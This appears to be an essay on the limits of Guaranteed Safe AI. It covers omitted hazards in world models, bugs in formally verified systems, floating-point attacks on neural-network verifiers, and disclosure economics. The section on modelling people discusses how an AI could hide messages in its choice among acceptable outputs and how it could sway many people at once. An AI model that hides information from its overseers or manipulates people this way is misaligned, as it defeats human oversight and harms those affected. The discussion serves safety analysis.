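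An error counts toward the estimate of δ only if somebody notices it. Operators who log demand, flow and stored energy will record a hot afternoon at 100 MW as six hours in which the model was right. Such records can reveal a wrong value for a quantity in the model but are much less likely to reveal that a quantity is missing, so a δ estimated from them leaves out many of the errors it was supposed to allow for.

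In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that GS AI only moves the problem, because the developer must still convince others that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to ask directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't matter. The two activities are less opposed than this suggests, because anyone building a world model first needs such a list of threats. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty lies in showing that the model matches the world. The talk's main example of this difficulty, the screening of synthetic DNA, has become the most concrete dispute about omissions in GS AI.

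### The dispute over DNA screening

Laboratories order DNA by specifying its sequence, and some machines can make it on the spot. As one application, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch an AI system that checks each requested sequence and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious bound. The specification would reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to human health. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

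Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposals, argued in August 2024 that nobody is close to building such a model. Dickson thinks precisely predicting how a new virus will affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, and the researchers chose an unusually simple cell to make that possible. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed measurements of its initial state, which nobody knows how to take.

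Hatfield-Dodds reaches the same conclusion by pointing out that scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Proving that a sequence is safe for humans would therefore, according to Hatfield-Dodds, take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues had already conceded part of this point. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, since that also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from data and allowing generously for uncertainty.

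Ammann replied that the critics were asking for precision when a guarantee needs only soundness. Predicting how often an infected person will cough would indeed take an impossible amount of measurement and computing. But Ammann argued that to guarantee a virus cannot infect anyone, it is enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, which involves only a tiny patch of cell surface rather than a whole body. Ammann accepts that this cautious test would also block some helpful gene therapies. The test is beyond present capabilities, and Ammann offered it as an illustration of one part of a larger defence that would include stocks of antibodies and monitoring for dangerous sequences.

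The reply does answer Dickson's claim that only a simulation of the whole body would do. Whether a virus can enter a cell is a much easier question than how ill it will make someone, and a model can give a conservative answer without being exact. However, Ammann gets the easier question by changing the specification. The criterion equates safety with a virus's inability to enter human cells, so it leaves out every harm that does not begin that way, including harm from toxic substances and from organisms other than viruses, and damage to the crops, livestock and wild species that people depend on. The specification that Dalrymple, Ammann and colleagues sketched in their paper does mention toxic chemicals.

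Even with a flawless proof that a sequence passes Ammann's test, a reviewer would still need assurance about the other harms from another source. The list of permitted sequences that Omohundro has in mind would avoid the biological calculation, but every entry would depend on a board's judgement. Either approach seems more promising than the full simulation that Dickson describes. Both approaches guarantee something narrower than "safe for humans", but people may take either guarantee to mean that.

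### Where the bugs were in three verified systems

Ammann publicly stated the criterion and its drawback, so nobody could accuse Ammann of concealing what it omits. Verified software has a longer record of omissions made without bad intent, by teams that wanted their proofs to hold and published their code.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to keep their data consistent even when some of them crash or messages arrive late. The rules for doing this, known as protocols, are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers read the code and documentation, deliberately disturbed the network and file system, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred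 in the others. Their search lasted more than eight months and included the protocols, but all 16 bugs they found were elsewhere.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check that was always true, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool that reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer, the unverified code that joins the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server that deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |

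Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer could make servers crash or hang. The components that contained the 16 bugs typically consist of only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny share of everything that had to be correct for the proofs to hold.

Many of these bugs closely resemble problems on the power line. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its programmers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so events missing from the model happened in ordinary use. One lost message could keep a server's users from ever seeing an update. Verdi's proof did not account for memory use. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack space and crashed the server helping it catch up.

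IronFleet's specification did not forbid a server from carrying out the same request twice, which matters if the request is a payment. The program contained code to prevent this, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because they had set out to prove linearizability, which as they understood it did not include such protection. They added a comment to the source code to say so. Experts on both sides had read the same formal statement and disagreed about which failures it covered.

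For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample. But the long search found no protocol bugs in the verified prototypes, which is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. The failures were concentrated where the proofs relied on assumptions about the network, the disk or the user's needs that the developers had written down and nobody had checked.

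### The Wi-Fi handshake

A more famous omission lasted for 12 years in WPA2, the security protocol that has protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to set up a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this "four-way handshake" keeps the key secret even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption itself is secure as long as it never uses the same key with the same packet number twice.

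In his 2017 talk *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, on work with Frank Piessens, Vanhoef explained how an attacker within radio range could still read the traffic. When the laptop receives the third message, it installs the key, sets its packet number to zero, and sends the fourth message as confirmation. The access point resends the third message if the confirmation doesn't arrive, so an attacker can make the laptop reinstall the same key and reset the packet number to zero just by blocking the confirmation.

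The reset matters because the encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the packet number. After a reset, two different packets, p₁ and p₂, go out with the same stream k. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted packets gets

(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

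The stream has cancelled out, so anyone who knows what one packet contained can work out the other.

Both sets of proofs remained correct. The attacker never learned the key, and the encryption proofs depended on an explicit condition. But nobody had proved that the handshake would meet that condition. Vanhoef observes that the combination of the two parts had no proof, and that the handshake proofs did not model retransmission. In terms of the power line example, the model lacked an action (resending a message) and a side effect (resetting the packet number).

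Nothing suggests that anyone left these hazards out on purpose. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) partly blames the difficulty of analysing a combined protocol, where the number of cases grows very quickly. It also partly blames the IEEE, which publishes the standard, because outside researchers had trouble getting the documents and the standard didn't formally describe the handshake's states. Vanhoef found the flaw while rereading code for a different paper and wondering what would happen if one function ran twice.

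Formal methods could represent the hazard once somebody had found it. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to show the attack. Their model of the standard, which runs to more than 3,000 pages, includes retransmission, key changes and a power-saving mode that looks irrelevant to security but had turned out to matter. They also dropped the usual assumption of perfect encryption, so that the attacker could exploit a repeated packet number. They proved that, with certain countermeasures in place, the keys stay secret and the handshake works as intended.

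That proof was useful because informal reasoning about the flaw had already failed once. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found variants of the attack that bypassed both their own first countermeasures and the slightly different one the IEEE had adopted. The formal model covered variants of a known hazard better than expert judgement had, but formal modelling had not alerted anyone to that hazard in the preceding 12 years.

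### Verified software from AI agents

AI agents can now write programs and prove them correct at a small fraction of the former cost, and the first reports on such software find errors in familiar places. One report, at kirancodes.me, concerns lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof, in the language Lean, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Over a weekend, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude ran more than 105 million tests on the program. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. That fault affected every version of the runtime released up to then. The agent also found that a malicious file could stall the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which nobody had verified. The report, as quoted by jmason.ie (2026), attributes this second bug to a missing specification.

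*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) covers a larger collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with built-in support for proof. Standard test cases, trials with other programs and human review of the specifications caught errors that the proofs had missed. The paper ranks a specification that does not match its published standard as the largest remaining risk. It also acknowledges a danger of shared assumptions in the process, since a program will pass its tests if one agent misreads the standard and writes both. It proposes that independent agents derive the program and its tests separately from the same standard.

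Separate agents would not help when the standard itself is wrong, as it sometimes is. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs for checking the answers of other software. Independent reviewers of the specifications then found real defects that the agents' own tests had missed, some of them in the published standards. A developer who faithfully copied such a standard would have inherited an omission from a committee with no stake in the product's approval.

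## Idealizations that keep a guarantee valid and idealizations that break it

Every model leaves out most details, and most models also contain statements that their makers know to be false. Physics students calculate with frictionless slopes, and the battery on the power line is modeled as responding instantly, which no real battery does. Philosophers of science call such a deliberate simplification or falsehood an idealization, and they generally defend the practice. A safety guarantee can also remain valid despite some idealizations, but for different reasons than those that make them acceptable in science.

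### Idealization in explanation

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg classified idealizations by what scientists hope to gain from them. Galilean idealization distorts a system to make the mathematics manageable, and scientists expect to remove the distortions as their methods improve. Minimalist idealization keeps only the core causes of a phenomenon and permanently leaves out the rest, because including more would obscure the explanation. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several models that contradict each other, as weather forecasters do, and don't expect to merge them.

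Suppose the real battery takes up to two seconds to respond. An engineer explaining why the battery relieves the power line can ignore the delay, because it doesn't affect the explanation. But the specification requires that the flow never exceed 100 megawatts (MW), so two seconds at 102 MW would violate it. Galilean idealizations are made in the hope of correcting them later, but a later correction doesn't help a town that connects the controller now.

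Minimalist models are also risky because they leave out causes that rarely matter, and a guarantee that allows one failure in a million depends heavily on those causes. A minimalist would keep demand and discharge, which account for almost everything that happens on the line. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about learned models, which may predict a task's rewards well and still be inadequate for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward yet differ in the variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. Wang and colleagues also note that planning software can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An error too small to spoil an explanation can therefore determine what the system does.

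Verifying a controller in several models, which the definition of GS AI permits, can miss a failure that occurs only when conditions from different models combine. Suppose the town buys a battery that holds 90 megawatt-hours (MWh), and the developer verifies the controller in two models. One has a new battery and a hot day, when the line can carry only 95 MW, so the battery must supply 15 MW for 6 hours during the worst peak, or exactly 90 MWh. The other has a cool day and an old battery that holds 81 MWh, of which the worst peak uses 60. Both proofs succeed, but neither model includes a hot day with an old battery. On such a day, the battery runs out after 81 ÷ 15 = 5.4 hours, and the line carries 110 MW, 15 MW over its limit, for the last 36 minutes of the peak.

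### Sound overapproximation

A guarantee tolerates falsehood in one direction only. A world model is a sound overapproximation of a real system if it allows everything that the system can do, and perhaps more. Write R for the set of things that can really happen under the policy, and M for the set that the model allows. Soundness means that

R ⊆ M

If a proof shows that nothing in M violates the specification, then nothing in R violates it either, even if M includes many things that could never happen.

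The same reasoning works for probabilities. If the true distribution is in m, the true probability of meeting the specification is at least the score ψ(π, m), which is the lowest probability that any distribution in m gives. Adding distributions to m can lower the score, which makes the guarantee weaker but not false. Removing distributions can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, and the guarantee may become false if the true distribution was among those removed.

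In the dispute over DNA screening, Ammann asked for soundness in this sense rather than precision. In another of Ammann's examples, a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. That prediction can be true even though it doesn't specify whether the temperature will be 12 or 49.

Modellers usually get this kind of vagueness from nondeterminism, which means listing what may happen without saying how likely each possibility is. A nondeterministic model of a driver at a junction might allow the driver to turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds in all three cases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that "nondeterministic" does not mean "probabilistic", although each listed behaviour may involve chance. Demand in the battery model is nondeterministic because the model allows any daily pattern within the limits.

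A modeller can also discard detail without losing soundness. Dalrymple and colleagues call a coarser model a sound abstraction if it has a matching step for every step the detailed system can take. For instance, a model could record only which 10 MWh band the battery's charge is in. If the charge is between 20 and 30 MWh and the battery then delivers 5 MWh, the coarse model must allow the charge to end up in either the same band or the one below, which is less informative than the exact figure but still true.

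Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires overapproximation only "if feasible". A reviewer therefore can't assume that a GS AI guarantee rests on a sound model, and has to examine the model's simplifications.

### The direction of the error

The reviewer can ask whether each simplification adds or removes behaviours, relative to the specification in question. Suppose the town's actual demand never exceeds 105 MW. Assuming that it may reach 110 MW adds demand patterns that will never occur, so the proof still holds for the ones that will. However, the proof requires twice the battery capacity the town needs, since a 6-hour peak at 105 MW would take only 30 MWh.

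Assuming that the battery responds instantly excludes every behaviour in which discharge lags behind demand. If demand climbs by 1 MW per second when a factory starts up, and the battery responds two seconds late, the flow reaches 102 MW. To repair the model, the developer could allow any delay up to two seconds and any climb up to 1 MW per second, and have the controller aim for 98 MW. The flow could then never exceed 98 + 2 = 100 MW. But on the worst permitted day the battery would have to supply 12 MW for 6 hours, or 72 MWh, and it holds only 60 MWh. The town would need a battery at least 20% larger, which the original proof did not show.

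An idealization can be safe for one specification and unsafe for another. Suppose the battery holds 66 MWh when new, and a cautious modeller enters 60 in the model. This is conservative for the limit on the line, because spare energy never causes an overload. Now suppose a second specification requires the wall around the battery to contain any fire, and the wall can withstand a fire fed by up to 62 MWh. The developer can prove that the wall would contain a fire in the modelled 60 MWh battery, but a fire in the real battery could burn through it.

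The modeller can fix the problem with nondeterminism, by letting the capacity be anything from 60 to 66 MWh. The proof about the line then has to hold at 60 MWh and the proof about the wall at 66 MWh, so the proof about the wall correctly fails. Whether an assumption is conservative depends on the specification, so a model that a reviewer has approved for one specification needs checking again when the developer reuses it for another.

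### Vacuous guarantees

Assumptions can rule out every behaviour. Suppose a planner who wants a severe test assumes that demand reaches 110 MW at some point every day. A colleague who knows the substation adds that its transformer never lets the town draw more than 105 MW. Each assumption seems reasonable, but no day can satisfy both. M is therefore empty, and trivially nothing in it violates the specification. By the usual mathematical convention, the lowest probability over an empty set of distributions is 1, so the controller gets a perfect score.

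Let P be "demand reaches 110 MW today" and let Q be "the line never carries more than 100 MW". The planner assumes P, so at least one of P and Q is true. The transformer's limit implies that P is false, so Q must be true. Since this argument never uses the content of Q, the developer could prove in the same way that the line always carries more than 100 MW, and a proof checker would accept both proofs.

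This is a vacuous guarantee, a valid proof whose assumptions are never met together. Software can search for outright contradictions, but some contradictions arise only when there are severe days. The battery model assumes that the battery starts each day with 60 MWh. If the model is extended to a whole year, a realistic added assumption is that the battery recharges at no more than 2 MW during the 18 hours outside the peak, which restores at most 36 MWh. After a day that used all 60 MWh, the battery cannot start the next day full, as the model requires, so the model contains no such days except possibly the last of the year. The assumptions can all hold together in a mild year, so a reviewer who checked only for that would find no problem, even though the proof would not cover a run of severe days.

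A guarantee is also vacuous if almost anything satisfies its specification. The always-true check that Fonseca and colleagues found is a small example.

### Neural networks verified as if numbers were exact

Researchers who verified neural networks reasoned as if computers worked with exact real numbers, an idealization that sounds far more innocent than an instant battery. But computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and they round the result of each operation. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again, because the format has no room for the extra digit. So (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 comes to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) comes to 2⁵³ + 2.

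Rounding can break a property that holds for real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks that turns x into x / (|x| + 1). For real numbers, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, increasing x from 15 by about three millionths lowers the output slightly from 0.9375.

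Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could use floating-point errors. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The property to verify was that a network's answer for an image would stay the same if somebody changed each pixel by up to a fixed amount, which for the digits was a tenth of the range from black to white. They used MIPVerify, a "complete" verifier, which means it should either prove the property or produce an altered image that breaks it. MIPVerify did not model the rounding in the network or in its own calculations.

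Jia and Rinard dimmed an image until the verifier MIPVerify only just certified that no permitted alteration could change the network's answer. They then used MIPVerify to find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the answer, and tried random adjustments of around one part in five million to that altered image. Sometimes the running network gave a different answer despite the certification.

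They tried the attack on 32 images from each of the two collections, using five implementations of the network's arithmetic, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The implementations would give the same results in exact arithmetic, but they round differently. The attack worked in 32 of 64 cases on an implementation that used a fast method with larger rounding errors, and in 8 of 64 on the most resistant one. In terms of the direction test, assuming exact arithmetic removed small fluctuations in the network's output that were enough to change the answer on a borderline image.

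CROWN, a less precise verifier, did better. It overestimates how much a network's output can vary, so it sometimes fails to certify a safe image. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed, borderline versions. Here the overestimate happened to make up for the rounding error that CROWN ignores. Jia and Rinard warned against relying on this, and built a network with specially chosen weights for which CROWN issued a false certificate. They also rejected the fix of verifying a slightly larger range of alterations than one intends to claim, because nothing guarantees that the extra margin exceeds the rounding error.

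Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, put that kind of margin to a harder test. The certifier in question was itself formally verified and calculated in exact fractions, so the only rounding it ignored was the network's. It computes a bound, L, on how fast the lead of the winning answer can shrink as the image changes, and certifies an image for changes up to size r if

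lead > L × r

The margin worked well for ordinary networks. Murray's search found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, and found none for test images with changes of the size people normally use.

Murray then altered the digit network by adding a million to each value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost perfectly cancel, and L stays the same. In floating point, the huge intermediate values cause large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted change to the image that changed the network's answer. Altering a network for colour photographs in the same way let Murray refute 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

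Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that anyone who treats floating-point numbers as real numbers will reach "completely irrelevant" conclusions. Murray's results for ordinary networks suggest that this is too harsh. But the results for altered networks matter more to a reviewer, because the developer supplies the weights. An idealization that is harmless for most networks can be false for the one under review, and this certifier could not distinguish the two cases.

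Verifiers have responded unevenly since 2020. Murray's own remedy is to demand a bigger lead:

lead > L × r + the largest possible effect of rounding

Allowing for rounding makes the model of the network an overapproximation again, but it reduces the share of images certified, by amounts that vary a good deal. For digits, the share fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. For the colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, although measuring the network's actual rounding beforehand raised it to 32.95%. With 16-bit numbers, the allowance for rounding is so large that the method certifies nothing. Murray calls such a certifier vacuous, but its model allows too much, which is the opposite of the fault in a vacuous guarantee.

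Many leading tools still assume exact arithmetic. Murray's list of them includes α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2025 competition. PyRAT, which came third, is sound for floating point, according to its team's description in the competition report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The organisers checked claimed counterexamples by running the actual network. When tools disagreed and nobody had a valid counterexample, the organisers accepted the claim that the property held, so a proof that assumed exact arithmetic could earn full marks.

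Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%.

VNN-LIB, the standard language for describing problems to verifiers, now at least lets people state which arithmetic they mean. Its first version had no way to specify the type of number, but version 2.0 distinguishes floating-point formats from approximate real numbers. The order of operations can also affect the result, and a graphics chip may add the same numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor. In slides from February, the car-parts maker Continental (2026) reported a verifier that allows for these differences in order.

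### Modelling people

Rounding errors have a known maximum, so a verifier can allow for all of them and often still prove something useful. No comparable limit is known for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that an accurate one would amount to a general AI system. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model that would give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check the specification against every one. A project could combine this with a much stricter model of its own machinery.

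The battery model already does something similar. It covers everyone in the town and assumes almost nothing about them except limits on how much power they draw together and for how long. This works here because physical equipment could enforce the 110 MW limit whatever people wanted.

Adding an operator in the control room makes the problem much harder. If the operator may do anything, they could switch the battery off at the peak, and then no policy can meet the specification. The developer could assume that the operator follows the manual, but that leaves many of the behaviours that cause accidents out of the model.

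Ammann accepts limits of this kind. In replying to critics, Ammann recommended GS AI for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and thought it less suited to problems that depend on individual behavior, unless something like the law of large numbers averages out the differences between people. Ammann does not consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally.

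Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the GS AI paper was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the urgent dangers of general AI when arguing that it is important. Ammann had said that GS AI was meant for AI systems capable of exploiting human psychology, so another commenter, with a background in program synthesis, asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. If the plan was to confine such systems to tasks that avoid the problem, the commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work that left.

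In replying to the critics, Ammann included a way to avoid modelling the mind of whoever reads the system's output. If 1,024 different schedules for the battery would all be acceptable, an AI system can hide 10 bits of information in its choice among them, and over many days that could add up to a message. If the verifier also requires a proof that the answer is the only correct one, the system can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This would work for some engineering problems, but few requests for advice or writing have a single correct answer.

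In an earlier discussion of the paper, a critic expected sufficiently cautious constraints to paralyse the AI system. A defender of the approach agreed that this was the most likely way for it to fail, but thought some ambitious jobs could avoid it, such as installing solar panels with robots that speak to people only from a tightly structured script. The critic replied that a malicious system could still influence people indirectly through its actions.

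Hatfield-Dodds's verdict is too sweeping if it covers every system that involves people, since a limit on total demand is a sound and useful description of a town. The critics have the stronger case for systems that work by talking to people. A nondeterministic model of such a system would have to allow for a user who reacts to a harmless sentence by doing something terrible, and any assumption that excludes this user is a claim about psychology that needs justification.

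The law of large numbers may not apply to a group of people if an AI system can influence them all at once. Suppose 20,000 homes each have a 2-kilowatt heater that is on one evening in ten. If the households decide independently, about 2,000 heaters will be on, drawing 4 MW, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 0.2 MW. But if the AI controller can message every household that electricity will be cheap at six o'clock, all 20,000 heaters may come on together and draw 40 MW. A model that still treated the households as independent would assign that outcome a probability of almost zero.

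## What a reviewer may infer when a hazard is missing

A reviewer who notices that the battery model leaves out fire may also learn something about the developer, who may never have thought of fire or may have found that the proof fails once the model includes it. Economists have studied inferences of this kind since about 1980, mostly for sellers who know more about a product than their buyers do. Their best-known result is that, under strong conditions, a process called unravelling leaves a seller with nothing to gain by withholding information.

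### How unravelling works

Suppose a grid battery's chance of catching fire in a year is 1, 2, 3 or 4 in 1,000, and a reviewer considers the four figures equally likely. Each developer knows the figure for its own battery and can prove it at no cost. The higher the reviewer estimates the risk to be, the stricter the conditions it sets for approval.

If no developer publishes a figure, the reviewer's best estimate for each battery is the average, 2.5 in 1,000. Developers with figures of 1 and 2 would do better by publishing, so they do. The remaining figures, 3 and 4, average 3.5, so developers with 3 publish as well. Only developers with 4 still don't publish, so the reviewer infers that any unpublished figure is 4.

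Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says only that there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". A vague claim therefore helps the seller no more than silence does. Grossman deliberately chose a seller with no competitors or repeat customers, who would have the most to gain from misleading buyers.

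Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, and gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example. In his proof, a seller can always report everything, so the report the seller chooses must give the buyer an estimate at least as favourable as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the seller's motives can't be too optimistic on average, so the buyer's estimate must always equal the fully informed one.

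The result holds only if the buyer knows that the seller has the information, disclosure is free, and the buyer can check what is disclosed. The buyer must also be sceptical, which here means assuming the worst that fits what the seller has said. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A GS AI certificate lets a reviewer check what the developer proved, but not whether the developer has reported everything they know.

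### Why some silence survives

Modelling a hazard takes work, and a cost of disclosure can stop the unravelling partway. The standard account is Verrecchia's, from 1983, which Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, reduces to one equation. Let x be the value of a firm, c the cost of disclosing it, and T the value at which a firm gains equally from disclosing and keeping quiet. Then

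T − c = the average of x among firms with x ≤ T

The left side is what a firm worth T has left after paying to disclose, and the right side is what buyers will pay for a firm that says nothing. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs 10, then T is 20, because a firm worth 20 ends up with 10 whether or not it discloses. All firms worth less than 20 keep quiet. If disclosure costs 50 or more, all firms keep quiet.

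Disclosure can also be difficult because the reviewer lacks the training to understand it. In Grossman's example, a doctor could explain a contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient four years of medical training. A battery maker might have an excellent reason to think that fire cannot spread between cells, but have similar difficulty explaining it to a reviewer who is not a chemist.

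*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that costly disclosure need not leave any firm silent, though economists have often said it must. If extremely bad outcomes are common enough, buyers think so poorly of a silent firm that even firms with bad news pay to disclose it. By analogy, leaving out a hazard should hurt a developer most when the hazard could be catastrophic, provided the reviewer has thought of it.

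A silent party may also have no information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to reveal. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager with bad news from a manager with no news. An uninformed manager cannot prove that he has no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this answer further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

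Suppose that, in the battery example, half the developers have never measured their fire risk and so have nothing to publish. Their batteries average 2.5 in 1,000. If developers with figures of 3 and 4 also keep quiet, the average for all the silent developers is about 2.83. A developer with a figure of 3 now prefers silence, because publishing would raise the reviewer's estimate from 2.83 to 3. Developers with figures of 1 and 2 still publish, but the unravelling goes no further.

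A developer can also withhold part of its evidence. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a trader whose early returns were poor can pretend to have started later, because nobody else knows how long the full record is. A developer could do the same with the operating records that support δ, the bound on model errors. If the model failed once in its first 10,000 hours and never in the next 30,000, the developer could submit only the later hours, and the record would show no failures.

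A missing date raises a similar problem. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) considers a seller whose observation is exact but may be old. When certifying the observation's age costs something, only sellers with recent observations do so. A reviewer who finds an undated measurement of the battery's capacity therefore has some reason to think it is old and was taken before the cells wore down.

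Unravelling may not start if the reviewer can only approve or refuse. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines how much a seller can hide from a buyer who faces such a choice. Suppose the reviewer approves any battery whose expected fire risk is at most 3 in 1,000. If all four kinds of developer stay silent, the expected risk is their average, 2.5, so the reviewer approves them all, including those at 4. The safer developers have no reason to publish their figures, since they already have approval. If the reviewer announced that silence would count as 4, every developer at 3 or below would publish, and the reviewer could refuse the rest.

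### A calculation for one missing hazard

Suppose a reviewer notices that a safety proof omits fire and wants to know how worried to be. Before seeing the model, the reviewer thought there was a 0.3 chance that fire is a serious hazard at this site and a 0.8 chance that the developer had studied it and knew the answer. Fire is equally likely to be serious whether or not the developer knows. A developer who knows includes fire in the model only if it is harmless. In 1,000 such cases, the expected numbers are:

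| | Fire is serious | Fire is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does not know | 60, all omitted | 140, all omitted |
| Developer knows | 240, all omitted | 560, all included |

Fire is missing from 440 models and is serious in 300 of those cases, so its omission raises the reviewer's probability that fire is serious from 0.30 to 300/440, or about 0.68. The developers' behaviour is consistent with this inference, because a developer who knows that fire is serious can keep the reviewer's probability at 0.68 by omitting it, whereas including it would raise that probability to 1.

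If developers who know fire is harmless leave it out half the time to save effort, there are 280 more harmless omissions, and the probability that a missing fire hazard is serious falls to 300/720, or about 0.42. If every developer knows whether fire is serious and including it takes no effort, only serious cases are missing, so the probability is 1 and unravelling occurs again. Knowledge alone does not produce that result. If every developer knows but harmless fires are still left out half the time, the probability is only 300/650, or about 0.46.

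A single formula covers all these cases. Write s for the initial probability that the hazard is serious and k for the probability that the developer knows. Let a be the chance that a developer who knows includes the hazard if it is harmless, and b the chance if it is serious. After an omission, the odds that the hazard is serious are

s/(1 − s) × (1 − kb)/(1 − ka)

In the original case, a is 1 and b is 0. If a and b are equal, the omission is no evidence either way about whether the hazard is serious, however much the developer knows. If b is larger than a, the omission makes the hazard less likely to be serious. For example, suppose a careful developer includes 90% of the serious hazards it knows about but only half of the harmless ones, so a is 0.1 and b is 0.5. With s at 0.3 and k at 0.8, the probability that an omitted hazard is serious drops from 0.3 to about 0.17. The same omission,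 such as leaving out fire, can therefore be alarming or mildly reassuring, depending on which hazards the developer tends to leave out.

To use the formula, a reviewer has to estimate all four quantities. Fire records from similar sites would help with s. For k, the reviewer can consider whether textbooks describe the hazard and whether the developer's tests would have revealed it. The rest of the model gives some indication of a. If it includes squirrels in the transformer, the developer was evidently willing to model minor hazards, so the absence of fire is harder to explain as an attempt to save effort. The quantity b is the hardest to estimate because the serious hazards that developers successfully conceal don't appear in any record.

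Modest uncertainty about these inputs can change the answer a lot. With s at 0.3 and b at 0, the answer ranges from 0.36 to 0.81 as k varies from 0.5 to 0.9 and a from 0.5 to 1. Developers may also know about a larger share of serious hazards than of harmless ones, because serious hazards are more likely to show up in tests. Suppose a developer would know about 95% of serious hazards but only half of harmless ones. If it includes all the harmless ones it knows about and none of the serious ones, the answer is 0.46. The 95% doesn't affect this result, because serious hazards are missing whether or not the developer knows about them.

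The reviewer can also ask the developer about fire. The developer then can't claim never to have thought of it, though it can still say it doesn't know how serious the danger is. If a study would be quick and cheap, continued silence is much stronger evidence than the original omission was.

### Developers who choose what to know

The calculation above treats the developer's knowledge as fixed, but developers influence what they know by choosing which studies to commission. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) is one of a growing number of papers on senders who choose what to learn before choosing what to disclose.

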